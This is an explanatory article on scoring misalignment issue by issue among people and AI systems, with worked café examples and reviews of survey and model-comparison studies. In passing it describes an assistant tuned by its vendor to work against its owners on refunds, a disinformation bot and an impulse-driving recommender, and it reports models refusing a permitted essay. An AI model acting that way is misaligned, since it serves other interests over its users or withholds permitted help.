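# Measuring misalignment among many people and AI systems, issue by issue

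## What a misalignment score for a population says

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what people want, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. Researchers have usually treated misalignment as a property of one system, often a yes-or-no one, and have judged it against a single user or humanity as a whole. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a quantity that belongs to a population, meaning a group of people and AI systems who agree on some issues, clash on others and care about each to different degrees. The paper's model turns the clashes into a misalignment score from 0 to 1.

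A population is needed because the usual definitions of misalignment don't specify whose wishes or intentions count. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several of these definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales count goals as misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective", and Joe Carlsmith's definition refers to unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. If the worry is that AI systems might disempower humanity, the omission probably does little harm, since nearly everyone is on the same side. It matters much more for a news feed. Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen (2023), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, an earlier and shorter paper of the same name, use Facebook's AI as an example. People on the American right would call it misaligned because it subverts free speech, and people on the left because it amplifies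 disinformation, while Russian propagandists may find that it serves them well. They also describe a child who wants Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to play "Baby Shark" and a parent who wants anything else. On this view, misalignment is a relation between agents on an issue, so nobody can answer "is Alexa aligned?" until the question specifies with whom (the child or the parent) and on what (the music in the living room).

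The child and the parent also disagree with each other, and changing Alexa will not alter that. Surveys suggest that such disagreement is normal. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They chose among chatbot answers, including two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced answer. Preferences differed substantially within all five countries, so building one model per country would not remove the problem. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) links such differences to gender, education and cultural region. For example, respondents with graduate or professional degrees were more likely to ask for truthfulness and prudence and less likely to ask for politeness.

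Values can differ without conflicting, as when one assistant is both truthful and polite. *CoVal*, an OpenAI dataset from Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), offers better evidence of conflict. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries rated criteria for a good answer to contested prompts, and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases no single answer could reasonably satisfy every criterion. A misalignment score needs separate information about the direction of a person's preference and how much they care. The *CoVal* ratings, which run from −10 to 10, give the first by their sign and the second by their size.

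### The vocabulary, in one small case

Suppose Ruth and Dennis own a café together, and an AI assistant orders their supplies and answers customers' complaints. These three are the *agents*, the parties whose goals the analyst counts. An agent can be a person, an AI system or, if the analyst chooses, an organisation. Together the agents make up the *population*. Where to buy milk and how to handle complaints are two *issue areas*, matters on which agents can hold goals (Kierans and colleagues call them "problem areas").

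A *goal* is what an agent wants in one issue area or, for an AI system, what its training and instructions steer it towards. Ruth wants the cheapest wholesaler, Dennis wants the farm down the road, and the assistant's instructions steer it towards the cheapest wholesaler. On complaints, both owners want to refund customers, but the assistant offers store credit because its vendor tuned it to protect revenue. An agent may also have no goal in an area, like a waiter who has no view on milk.

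A *conflict value* is a number from 0 to 1 for two goals in the same issue area, where 0 means they are fully compatible and 1 means they are mutually exclusive. The café will have only one milk supplier, so the conflict value between choosing the wholesaler and choosing the farm is 1. Store credit and cash conflict less because the customer receives something either way, so one analyst might put their conflict value at 0.4 and another might put it at 0.6.

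| Pair | Milk supplier | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Dennis | 1 | 0 |
| Ruth and the assistant | 0 | 0.4 |
| Dennis and the assistant | 1 | 0.4 |

A misalignment score is the probability that two agents drawn at random hold incompatible goals. On the milk supplier, two of the three pairs conflict outright, so the score is two in three, or 0.67. On complaints, the three pairs have conflict values of 0, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.27. This average is also a probability, because Kierans and colleagues define a conflict value as the probability that two goals are incompatible. Each of these averages is an *issue score*. Averaging a pair's values across the two issues gives its *pair score*, which is 0.5 for the two owners, 0.2 for Ruth and the assistant, and 0.7 for Dennis and the assistant. Averaging over every pair and both issues gives the *overall score*, which here is 0.47.

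Changing the assistant can lower the score for the milk problem, but not to zero. If the owners tell it to favour the farm, it agrees with Dennis and conflicts with Ruth, so the issue score is still 0.67. If they remove its preference, the score drops to 0.33, because in the model an assistant without a goal conflicts with no one. The score cannot drop further, because no change to the assistant resolves the conflict between Ruth and Dennis. Somebody also still has to order the milk, so the improvement may matter less than it appears to.

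The table also shows that two agents can be closely aligned in one area and badly misaligned in others, which a single verdict on each pair would miss. Ruth and Dennis agree entirely on complaints and clash entirely on milk, while Ruth and the assistant agree on milk and partly clash on complaints. Kierans and colleagues call this the "strange bedfellows" effect. The phrase usually describes political enemies who back the same policy out of expediency, but the 2023 paper also describes a couple who fight over money and agree on how to raise their children. A person and an AI system can be such a pair too. Kierans and colleagues illustrate this with a retailer's shopping app, using conflict values they chose rather than measured. The customer and the recommender system have a conflict value of 0.1 for groceries, where quick suggestions save time. The value is 0.9 for household goods, because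 the customer is trying not to buy on impulse and the system is trying to maximise the value of the basket.

Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen point out that counting agreements is misleading when some issues matter more than others. Two agents who share four goals out of five look four-fifths aligned, even if the fifth is the one that matters. Anyone could also improve the figure by adding trivial issues on which everybody agrees. The model therefore uses an *importance weight*, from 0 to 1, to record how much one agent cares about one issue area. It multiplies each pair's conflict by a combination of the two agents' weights, so the quarrel over milk counts for less if Ruth's weight for it is only 0.2. With these weights, the score is better read as an average amount of conflict that the parties care about than as a plain probability.

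The score can also be used for populations with more than one AI system. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) describes an earthquake relief effort in which AI agents represent a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a commercial logistics firm. The agents have to cooperate to deliver medical aid, but each may pursue goals that diverge from the others'. These four agents form six pairs to score, not counting any pairs that include people.

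### From controversy to misalignment

The measure originated outside AI research. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) tried to explain why scientists insisted that there was no controversy over climate change while the public kept arguing about it. They proposed measuring *contention*, the chance that two randomly chosen people hold conflicting stances on a topic, and defined it only relative to a population. Both sides could then be right, since the topic was contentious among American adults and much less so among American scientists. But contention alone could not distinguish serious disputes from trivial ones. A viral photograph of a dress whose colours people could not agree on divided its viewers sharply, much as the Brexit referendum divided voters. Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan therefore added a second measure in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*,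 the conference version of the same year. They called it importance and defined it as the share of the population that a topic affects.

In a February 2022 workshop talk, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen (2022) applied the idea to AI almost term by term. They replaced topics with problem areas and stances with goals, and they allowed the population to include machines. One puzzle they wanted to explain was the disinformation bot, which is thoroughly aligned with its operators but thoroughly misaligned with most of the people who read its posts. A paper with the same title followed that year for a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its abstract includes corporations and nation-states among the entities that can be misaligned.

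Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues published the fuller model, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in April 2025. This version built importance weights into the main formula, combined several issue areas into one score, and added simulations and two case studies, which the 2023 paper had no space for. It has less empirical support than the 2017 contention model it grew out of, which was tested on opinion polls, votes and tweets. Most of the inputs to the misalignment case studies are numbers that the researchers assigned or assumed, apart from one set of weights that they took from the penalty coefficients of a driving simulator. So the model has a clear meaning and behaves sensibly in simulation, but the case studies do not show how misaligned any actual group of people and AI systems is.

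### What the number is good for, and what it omits

The score can be used to compare deployments. Suppose Ruth and Dennis try a rival assistant that differs only in that it refunds customers. The issue score for complaints falls from 0.27 to 0, the score for milk stays at 0.67, and the overall score falls from 0.47 to 0.33. The comparison is fair only if the analyst keeps the same population, issues and way of assigning conflict values. Otherwise the drop could come from a change in one of those rather than from the new assistant.

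A score can also help find people whom a system serves badly. In the café, that person is Dennis, whose pair score with the original assistant is 0.7, compared with Ruth's 0.2. Kierans and colleagues consider the same problem on a larger scale, where AI systems match one country's cultural preferences but are misaligned with a population elsewhere. They suggest that policymakers could require new frontier models to reach certain scores on a set of problem areas, but they do not test this.

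OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) comes close to an issue-by-issue comparison. About 1,000 people ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which I would argue is more useful to know than the overall rate of agreement.

 

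OpenAI also concedes that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone". The 80% figure may be too high, because the ranking model's earlier training on human preference data could have pulled its reading of the Spec towards the participants' views. The figure also measures agreement with the Spec, not with what deployed models do.

The model measures goals at one moment, but an analyst can repeat the measurement to track change. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues did this for contention, using decades of Gallup polls on legalising marijuana. Disagreement was low in the early 1970s, when most people opposed legalisation. It peaked around the time support passed 50%, then began to fall as the majority in favour grew. A falling score therefore means that a population is converging, but an analyst has to look at the underlying goals to see what it is converging on.

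The omissions arise because the model compares only goals. The score does not measure competence, actions or the harm they do, so an assistant that aims to refund customers but keeps sending the money to the wrong card has a conflict value of 0 with both owners. A population can also score low while behaving badly. One made up of disinformation bots and their operators would score close to 0, because the people they deceive are outside it. Kierans and colleagues list further limits. The model does not account for power, so an assistant that places every order counts the same as an owner who can only complain afterwards. It does not account for synergy, so two goals that help each other get the same 0 as two goals that merely coexist. It also lacks a method for finding out what an agent's goals are, which is the first step in using it in practice.

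A measurement proceeds in this order:

1. Decide which people, AI systems and organisations to count as the population.
2. Fix the list of issue areas.
3. Record each agent's goal in each area, or the fact that it has none.
4. Assign a conflict value to every pair of goals within an area.
5. Record importance weights, if the score will use them.
6. Compute the issue scores and set them side by side, unaveraged, as an *issue profile*; only then compute an overall score.
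7. Compute *block scores*, which cover pairs of one kind only: human with human, human with AI, or AI with AI.
8. Change the doubtful inputs, such as the 0.4 for store credit, and see whether the result holds.

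## Defining the issues and recording what people and AI systems want

The misalignment model allows each agent at most one goal per issue area, but people often have two. Kierans and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to eat a cookie, who wants to cut down on sugar but also wants to enjoy the cookie. They split the issue into "consuming sugar", where the person wants less, and "having the experience of eating a cookie", where the person wants more, so that each area contains one goal. They suggest answering the original question of whether to eat the cookie by combining the two preferences according to how much the person cares about each. They hypothesize that an analyst can split any issue on which one person holds conflicting preferences, but they test neither this hypothesis nor this way of combining preferences.

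Splitting can also make a real conflict disappear. Suppose Ruth and Dennis are deciding whether to put out cookies for the café's staff. Both want less sugar and both enjoy cookies, but Ruth cares more about the sugar and Dennis cares more about the enjoyment, so she says no and he says yes. On "cookies in the staff room" their conflict value is 1. After the split they agree about sugar and they agree about enjoyment, so both conflict values are 0. Importance weights cannot bring the quarrel back, because the model multiplies conflict by weight and the conflict is now zero. The owners disagree only about priorities, and neither of the new issues contains a question about priorities. (The split also gives one decision two places in any average over issues.)

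It is safer to define an issue by a decision that somebody has to make, and to split it only if people could settle the parts separately. The owners can choose a milk supplier without changing the complaints policy, so those are separate issues. A cookie and the sugar in it are one issue unless somebody bakes a sugar-free version. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that issue areas are hard to define when they contain sub-areas or depend on one another, and leave a more rigorous definition to future work.

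How abstract the issues are can also affect how much misalignment an analyst finds. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial language models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. They ran part of the analysis twice, once on a broad set of questions about values and opinions and once on 21 questions about abstract personal values, each of which describes a fictional person and asks how similar the respondent is. For most of the models, a respondent's country explained much less of the variation in alignment on the abstract questions than on the broad set. Wightman and colleagues note that two people can share abstract values and still hold opposite opinions on practical matters. An analyst who lists "fairness" as an issue may therefore miss a conflict that "adoption by same-sex couples" would reveal.

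Some survey questions are about facts rather than goals. The European Social Survey includes a question on whether gay and lesbian couples should have the same adoption rights as straight couples, which is close to a goal. It also includes questions on whether most people can be trusted and whether human activity causes climate change. Two people can disagree about those facts and still want the same things, so such questions should be left out of a misalignment score or replaced with questions about what somebody should do.

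### No goal, no answer and refusal

An empty cell in the record may mean that the agent wants nothing in that area, that the analyst never got an answer, or that a model refused to give one. These cases need different codes because only an agent without a goal has a conflict value of 0 with everyone else.

The conflict value between having a goal and having none is normally 0, but Kierans and colleagues note an exception. Persuasion aims to give other people goals, so a campaigner may conflict with someone who has no view and wants to keep it that way. They suggest either allowing a value above 0 or adding goals about persuasion itself, such as "Mind my own business."

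A missing answer is more dangerous because it can be mistaken for agreement. Suppose Dennis is on holiday when the analyst asks about milk. If the analyst records him as having no goal, only Ruth's and the assistant's matching goals remain, and the issue score is 0. When Dennis comes back and chooses the farm, the score rises to 0.67. Until he answers, the analyst should report the range from 0 to 0.67.

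Refusals are common enough to affect a comparison between models. When Wightman and colleagues asked ten models the survey questions, the refusal rate ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. They dropped eight questions that at least one model had not answered, so that they could compare all ten models on the same set. Most of the dropped questions concerned controversial topics or specific institutions, so the comparison omits some of the topics where conflict seems most likely. Four of the eight were also among the questions that human respondents most often left blank.

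Whether a refusal counts as a goal depends on the issue. If a model declines to rate its trust in the European Parliament, the analyst can reasonably record no answer. But if the issue is how an assistant should respond to a certain request, refusing is a response, and it conflicts with the goal of a user who wants help. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes complete rejections, firm rejections with an explanation, and soft rejections that offer alternatives. In one case from the paper, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but some suggested other ways to stay safe while others only refused. These two responses should have different conflict values with a frightened user.

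The refusal may also come from something other than the model. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for a synthetic biology study plan that ended in a refusal because of a separate classifier that screens Claude 4 Opus for biological risks. The user gets no study plan either way, so the analyst should decide in advance whether the agent is the model alone or the deployed product with its filters.

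### Finding out what people want

Surveys are the usual source for people's positions, since every respondent answers the same question. A representative sample matters more than a large one. The European Social Survey aims to cover everyone aged 15 or over who lives in a private household in the participating countries, and it supplies weights to correct for people who don't respond. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) uses data from iSideWith, a website that gives Americans political recommendations based on their answers to policy questions. Some of its questions have several million responses, but Rystrøm warns that users of online platforms tend to be younger, richer and better educated than the general population.

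A question's wording and answer scale can change the position that a survey records. The European Social Survey is testing this with a few questions about climate change. It randomly gives respondents one of three versions, with scales of 0 to 10, 1 to 5 and 0 to 4. An analyst who compares people with an AI system should give both the same version.

Asking people to judge concrete behaviour avoids some of the vagueness of a survey question. In OpenAI's collective alignment exercise, each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, without being asked to read the Model Spec. GPT-4o wrote one of the four answers, and a model that OpenAI had asked to represent different opinions wrote the other three. Participants could therefore choose only among the positions OpenAI had generated, although they could explain their choices, rate prepared criteria and add their own.

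Hitzig and colleagues released those criteria in two versions. The full version of *CoVal* has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. The core version keeps at most four for each prompt, selected for high ratings and compatibility with one another. Anyone measuring conflict needs the full version, because the core version excludes conflict by design and, according to Hitzig and colleagues, often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants. But the full version lacks some ratings. Participants rated the prepared criteria and any they added themselves, but they did not see the ones that others added. Nobody knows how many of the others would have opposed an added criterion, so an analyst should not count the missing ratings as zeros.

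People also don't always choose what they say they want. In a follow-up study with 982 participants, Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score new answers and then asked people to rank them. Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of the individual comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among participants, because the score combines many people's ratings and nobody's choices will match all of them. The criteria are useful evidence about goals, but an analyst who also has the rankings should keep both.

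All these methods mostly record first reactions. In a deliberative exercise, participants instead receive background information, hear from people who disagree with them and have time to reconsider before they answer. OpenAI lists the lack of deliberation as one of the limits of its study. Participants judged each behaviour in isolation, so someone could approve of erotica without considering children's safety, or of a political answer without considering mass persuasion.

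Deliberation may change the score, and whether to use answers from before or after it depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to predict how customers will react to an assistant next week, their first reactions are more relevant, since most customers will not have deliberated. For a rule meant to last for years, considered positions seem a better basis. A difference between an undeliberated score from one year and a deliberated score from the next should not be reported as progress, because deliberation itself may have changed the score.

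### Putting survey questions to AI systems

Two datasets from 2023 established the usual way of comparing models with people through surveys. OpinionQA, by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compares models' answers with those of demographic groups in the United States, and GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, with those of people in different countries. Both measure similarity on each question, then average the results without weighting questions by importance.

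Rystrøm's audit of Delphi, from the same year, is closer to the misalignment model because it used contention, the 2017 measure of how often two people hold conflicting stances. Delphi is a language model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on crowd workers' moral judgements. Rystrøm turned questions from iSideWith into statements, such as "Hate speech should be protected under the First Amendment", and used another model to reword each one because small changes in a prompt can change the answer. The audit compared the proportion of "yes" in Delphi's output with the proportion in each political party. Delphi's alignment was 0.11 higher with Democrats than with respondents as a whole, and 0.14 lower with Republicans. Its answers were no less certain on contentious topics than on uncontentious ones. One weakness of the comparison is that Delphi's answers were about whether a statement was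 ethical, while the respondents' answers were about whether they supported a policy.

The 2026 study by Wightman and colleagues is larger and more recent. They selected 47 questions and put each one to every model 20 times, in English, then took the most frequent answer as the model's position. For one person and one question, they define alignment as:

alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of answer options

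On a five-point scale, a person who answers 1 and a model that answers 5 are four steps apart, the maximum, but the formula gives them an alignment of 1 − 4/5, or 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 10, which has eleven options, answers at opposite ends get 0.09. As printed, the formula never reaches 0, and it gives total disagreement a higher alignment score on a shorter scale. Dividing by the number of options minus one would solve both problems.

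Another difficulty is that cautious models can score well by answering near the middle. A model that always picks the middle of a five-point scale is never more than two steps from anyone, so its alignment with every person is at least 0.6. Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to answer at the midpoint, had the highest average alignment of the ten models, at 0.745 (the lowest was 0.581). Wightman and colleagues checked whether some groups' tendency to give extreme answers could explain the differences between groups, and concluded that it did not explain the main findings. It is still doubtful that a model with a high average has taken people's side on anything. For example, if Ruth wants one supplier and Dennis wants another, an assistant that answers "somewhere in between" has not helped either of them.

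The average differences between groups were small. The largest gap between countries, between Sweden (highest) and Bulgaria (lowest), was about 0.09, and the gap between Protestants and Muslims was about 0.05. But averaging over many questions can hide larger gaps on a few. If a gap of 0.05 over 40 questions came entirely from four of them, the gap on those four would be 0.5. Wightman and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the lower scores of religious respondents, since several questions concern gender equality and same-sex relationships, and scoring each issue separately would show whether they are right.

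Taking the most frequent answer also discards information. DeepSeek V4 departed from its own majority answer in about a quarter of the calls, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose the café's assistant recommends the farm in 12 of 20 calls and the wholesaler in 8. By majority vote, it completely agrees with Dennis and conflicts with Ruth. But because a conflict value is a probability, the analyst can average over the calls instead, which gives a conflict of 0.4 with Dennis and 0.6 with Ruth.

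### When a model answers as somebody else

Researchers also use *persona* prompts, which ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a retired woman in Mexico with a primary education. The answer is the model's prediction of what such a person would say, so it should not be recorded as the AI system's own goal. If the predictions were good enough, they might be a cheap substitute for surveying people.

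da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested this with four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. They divided respondents in five countries into more than 600 groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and compared each group's answers with a model's imitation of it. Their score has three components, which a small example makes easier to follow. Suppose a town's farmers, shopkeepers and students are equally numerous, and a survey asks whether the café should buy local milk. With only two possible answers, the distance between two groups is the difference in their percentages.

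| Who says yes | Farmers | Shopkeepers | Students | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 90% | 50% | 40% | | | | |
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.80 | 0 | undefined | 1 |
| Model B | 50% | 90% | 40% | 0.73 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each real group and the model's version of it. Adaptability compares the median distance between groups in the model's answers with the median distance in the survey. It is 1 when the two are equal and falls when the model understates or exaggerates the differences. Structure is a rank correlation that measures whether the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart, with negative values set to 0. The Population Fidelity Score is the cube root of the product of these three components, so a model that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall, as both models do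 here. Da Silva and colleagues report agreement between the survey's centre and the model's centre separately, because a model can match the centre perfectly while getting every group wrong.

The real models resembled the ones in the table. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of getting an answer, the median accuracy was 0.83 but the median structure was only 0.06. Even a baseline that gave every group the survey average was at least as accurate in 157 of the 164 cases. Further training (fine-tuning) on Mexican survey data moved the models' centre towards the Mexican one by 0.038, but the overall fidelity score for Mexico fell by 0.010.

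The effect on a misalignment score depends on who is paired. In the invented town, 60% of people want local milk, so two residents chosen at random disagree 48% of the time. Both models reproduce that figure because they get the town's total right. But two real farmers disagree only 18% of the time, while two simulated farmers disagree 48% of the time under Model A and 50% under Model B. Simulated respondents might therefore be good enough for a single score on an issue across a whole population, but on this evidence they should not replace people in any comparison between groups.

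Results also depend on how researchers read a model's answer. Da Silva and colleagues sometimes used the probabilities a model assigned to each option and sometimes let it write a full answer. The two methods usually ranked models similarly on overall fidelity, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.88 depending on the question. For adaptability, the correlation dropped as low as 0.50, so a model that seems to flatten group differences under one method may not under the other.

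### Forcing a choice and watching behaviour

In a survey, a model can endorse honesty in one answer and helpfulness in the next. Forced trade-offs make it choose between them, which recovers the information about priorities that was lost when the cookie issue was split. Zhang and colleagues started with 3,307 values that earlier research had observed in Claude's conversations with real users. They drew random pairs of these values and had models write requests that put the two in tension. In one request, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The model can write the paragraph as asked or protect the interests of the business.

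Zhang and colleagues generated more than 410,000 such scenarios and analysed a more varied subset of 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, which was used to score the twelve answers. The measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each of the two values, whichever is larger. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

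The standard deviation of models' scores can be high even when few pairs of models conflict. If eleven models score 6 and one scores 0, the standard deviation is about 1.7, which passes the study's threshold of 1.5 for high disagreement, but only 11 of the 66 pairs (17%) conflict. If the models split six against six, the standard deviation is 3 and 55% of the pairs conflict. A misalignment score based on these data should therefore use the individual scores. The study also compares models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would side with the eleven or the one. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same scenarios and score their preferred responses on the same scale.

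Developers' documents are another possible source for an AI system's goals, but models do not always follow them. Zhang and colleagues asked three models to judge whether five OpenAI models had complied with the Model Spec. By majority vote, the judges rated all five as noncompliant or ambiguous in 9.7% of the scenarios where the five disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Models can also depart from the Spec when they agree with one another. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the Spec, models should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. An analyst would therefore record opposite positions on writing the essay depending on whether they relied on the Spec or on the models' behavior. The Spec also leaves room for interpretation, and any two of the three judges agreed only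 68% to 77% of the time.

For a deployed assistant, behaviour in realistic situations is generally better evidence than answers to a questionnaire, because behaviour is what affects users. Wightman and colleagues accept that multiple-choice answers are an imperfect measure of values, and cite work by Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) on the gap between models' stated values and their actions. But behaviour can also be ambiguous. The café's assistant may offer store credit because its vendor tuned it to protect revenue, or because it has misread the refund policy. Only the first explanation involves a goal, and telling the two apart requires more cases, such as a complaint where the policy plainly requires cash.

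### Which studies keep the issues separate

A misalignment score requires a position for every agent on every issue and, if the score uses weights, a measure of how much each agent cares about each issue. A study can be excellent for its own purpose and still not collect this information.

| Study | What it compares | Reports by issue? | Records importance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rystrøm | Delphi with US political parties | No, by party | No, assumes that every topic matters somewhat |
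| OpenAI | The public's rankings with the Model Spec | Yes, by section of the Spec | Not in its agreement figures |
| Zhang and colleagues | Twelve models with one another | Partly, with refusals by topic | No |
| Hitzig and colleagues | People's criteria with models' answers | Yes, by prompt | Yes, through the size of each rating |
| Wightman and colleagues | Ten models with European respondents | No, by country and social group | No |
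| da Silva and colleagues | Simulated groups with real ones | Yes, by question | No |

Wightman and colleagues use weights to correct for who responded to the survey, not to reflect how much anyone cares about a question. OpenAI's figure for each section of the Spec counts only the conversations that a model gave the top grade for relevance to that section.

For a small population, collecting new data may be easier than adapting any of these. The café's analyst could write ten realistic complaints and ask Ruth and Dennis separately what the assistant should do about each. The analyst would then run the assistant 20 times on each complaint, with its usual instructions, and keep every response, including refusals. The analyst should also record the exact wording, the date and the model version, since a vendor's update could change the assistant's position.

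## Scoring conflict on a single issue

Once every agent's goal is recorded, the analyst can calculate an issue's score by counting the pairs of agents whose goals conflict. This section sets every importance weight to 1, so each conflict counts in full, however little the agents care about it.

### Counting the pairs

The simplest case is one where the goals are mutually exclusive, so any two agents with different goals conflict completely. Draw one agent at random from a population of n, then another from those who remain. There are n × (n − 1) ways to do this. If a agents want one thing and b agents want another, there are a × b ways to draw someone from the first camp and then someone from the second, and a × b ways to draw them in the opposite order. The issue score adds up these conflicting draws for every two camps and divides by the total:

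issue score = (sum of 2 × a × b over every two camps) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

In the café, two agents want the wholesaler and one wants the farm, so the score is 2 × 2 × 1 ÷ (3 × 2), or 0.67, as before.

Agents without a goal count toward n but don't belong to any camp. If the café grows to ten agents, of whom four want the farm, four want the wholesaler and two have no view, the score is 32 ÷ 90, or 0.36. But the formula Kierans and colleagues print sums over a set of goals that includes "no goal", so programming it literally gives the wrong score of 64 ÷ 90, or 0.71.

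People without a goal can greatly lower a score. For the 2016 US presidential election, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues calculated a contention of 0.89 among voters. It dropped to 0.31 when they included the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who did not vote and counted them as having no stance. Two people can conflict only if both have a stance, so in a large population the score is proportional to the square of the share of people who have one (0.89 × 0.589² = 0.31). Analysts should report that share with the score so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects agreement or indifference.

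### How high the score can go

For a given number of goals, a population conflicts most when the goals are equally common. If there are k goals, each camp has n/k members. Any one agent then disagrees with n − n/k of the n − 1 others, and since this is true of every agent, it is also the score for the population:

maximum = (n − n/k) ÷ (n − 1) = n(k − 1) ÷ (k(n − 1))

As the population grows, n ÷ (n − 1) approaches 1, and the maximum approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two goals, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Kierans and colleagues call (k − 1)/k an "exclusive upper bound", but their own formula gives a higher maximum for every finite population. With two equally common goals, the score falls from 1 for two agents to 0.56 for ten and 0.505 for a hundred. The mistake makes almost no difference for a town, but it matters for a household or a café, where the milk score of 0.67 is already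 over the supposed limit. It would also be unfair to compare a couple who disagree, and therefore score 1, with a committee of ten split evenly between two goals, which scores 0.56.

The simulations match the formula. When Kierans and colleagues assigned goals at random, the scores varied widely in small populations and settled near (k − 1)/k in large ones. They also varied the share of 1,000 agents who held one goal, dividing the rest equally among the other goals. With three goals, the score was 0.50 when no agents held that goal, peaked at 0.67 when a third did, and fell to 0 when all did.

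Contention, the 2017 measure, differs from the 2025 misalignment model in two ways. First, Dori-Hacohen and colleagues allow the same person to be drawn twice, which makes the maximum exactly (k − 1)/k at any population size. This would also reduce the café's milk score to 0.44, because three of the nine possible draws pair an agent with itself. Second, they divide the result by that maximum, so that 1 is the highest possible contention for any number of stances. The Brexit referendum, in which 51.9% voted to leave, therefore has a contention of 1.00. The 2025 model doesn't rescale, so the same vote would score 0.50. Scores from the two models are comparable only after conversion.

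Rescaling makes it easy to see how close a population is to an even split, but the result depends on how many goals are on the list. Suppose 100 people are evenly divided between the farm and the wholesaler, and one of the farm's supporters switches to a third supplier. If the same person can be drawn twice, the chance of conflict rises from 0.50 to 0.51, because the person who switched now disagrees with everybody else. The rescaled score falls from 1.00 to 0.76, because a third goal raises the maximum from 0.50 to 0.67. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling may complicate comparisons between issues with different numbers of stances. In their comparison of scientists with the public, the question on climate change had three stances and all the others had two.

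For most purposes the unscaled score seems better, since it remains the chance that two agents conflict.

### The same index in other fields

If the same agent can be drawn twice and everyone has a goal, the formula reduces to 1 minus the sum of the camps' squared shares. Ecologists know this as the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two organisms drawn at random belong to different species. Economists call it fractionalization and apply it to ethnic and linguistic groups. According to *A Generalized Index of Fractionalization*, virtually every empirical study of ethnic and cultural diversity in economics has used it. The linguist Joseph Greenberg proposed the same calculation for languages, and Civico's *Measuring Linguistic Diversity* derives exact upper and lower bounds for it.

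Ecologists also have a measure that can describe the number of camps without the trouble with rescaling. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (Eguchi, 2026) defines an effective number of species as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Applied to goals, it gives the number of equal camps that would produce the same score. For the 100 people choosing a milk supplier, it rises from 2.00 before the switch to 2.04 afterwards, which fairly describes what happened.

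A town where people speak ten languages is diverse, but it doesn't necessarily have any quarrels. An analyst who uses the index to measure misalignment rather than diversity also claims that different goals exclude one another, and must check this for each issue. Some viewers of the photograph of the dress saw both colour schemes, even though it seems to offer a clean choice between the two.

### Partial agreement

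Suppose the café joins a chain, and 100 agents (owners, staff and AI assistants) disagree about how generous refunds should be. Forty want low refunds, 20 want something in the middle and 40 want high refunds. The 100 agents form 4,950 pairs. Agents in the middle are presumably closer to both sides than the two sides are to each other. To reflect this, the analyst can give each pair of goals a conflict value and multiply that pair's 2 × a × b term in the formula by it.

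| Positions | Pairs | All differences count fully | Neighbours conflict by half | The middle accepts either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low and middle | 800 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Middle and high | 800 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Low and high | 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same position | 1,750 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Issue score** | 4,950 | **0.65** | **0.48** | **0.32** |

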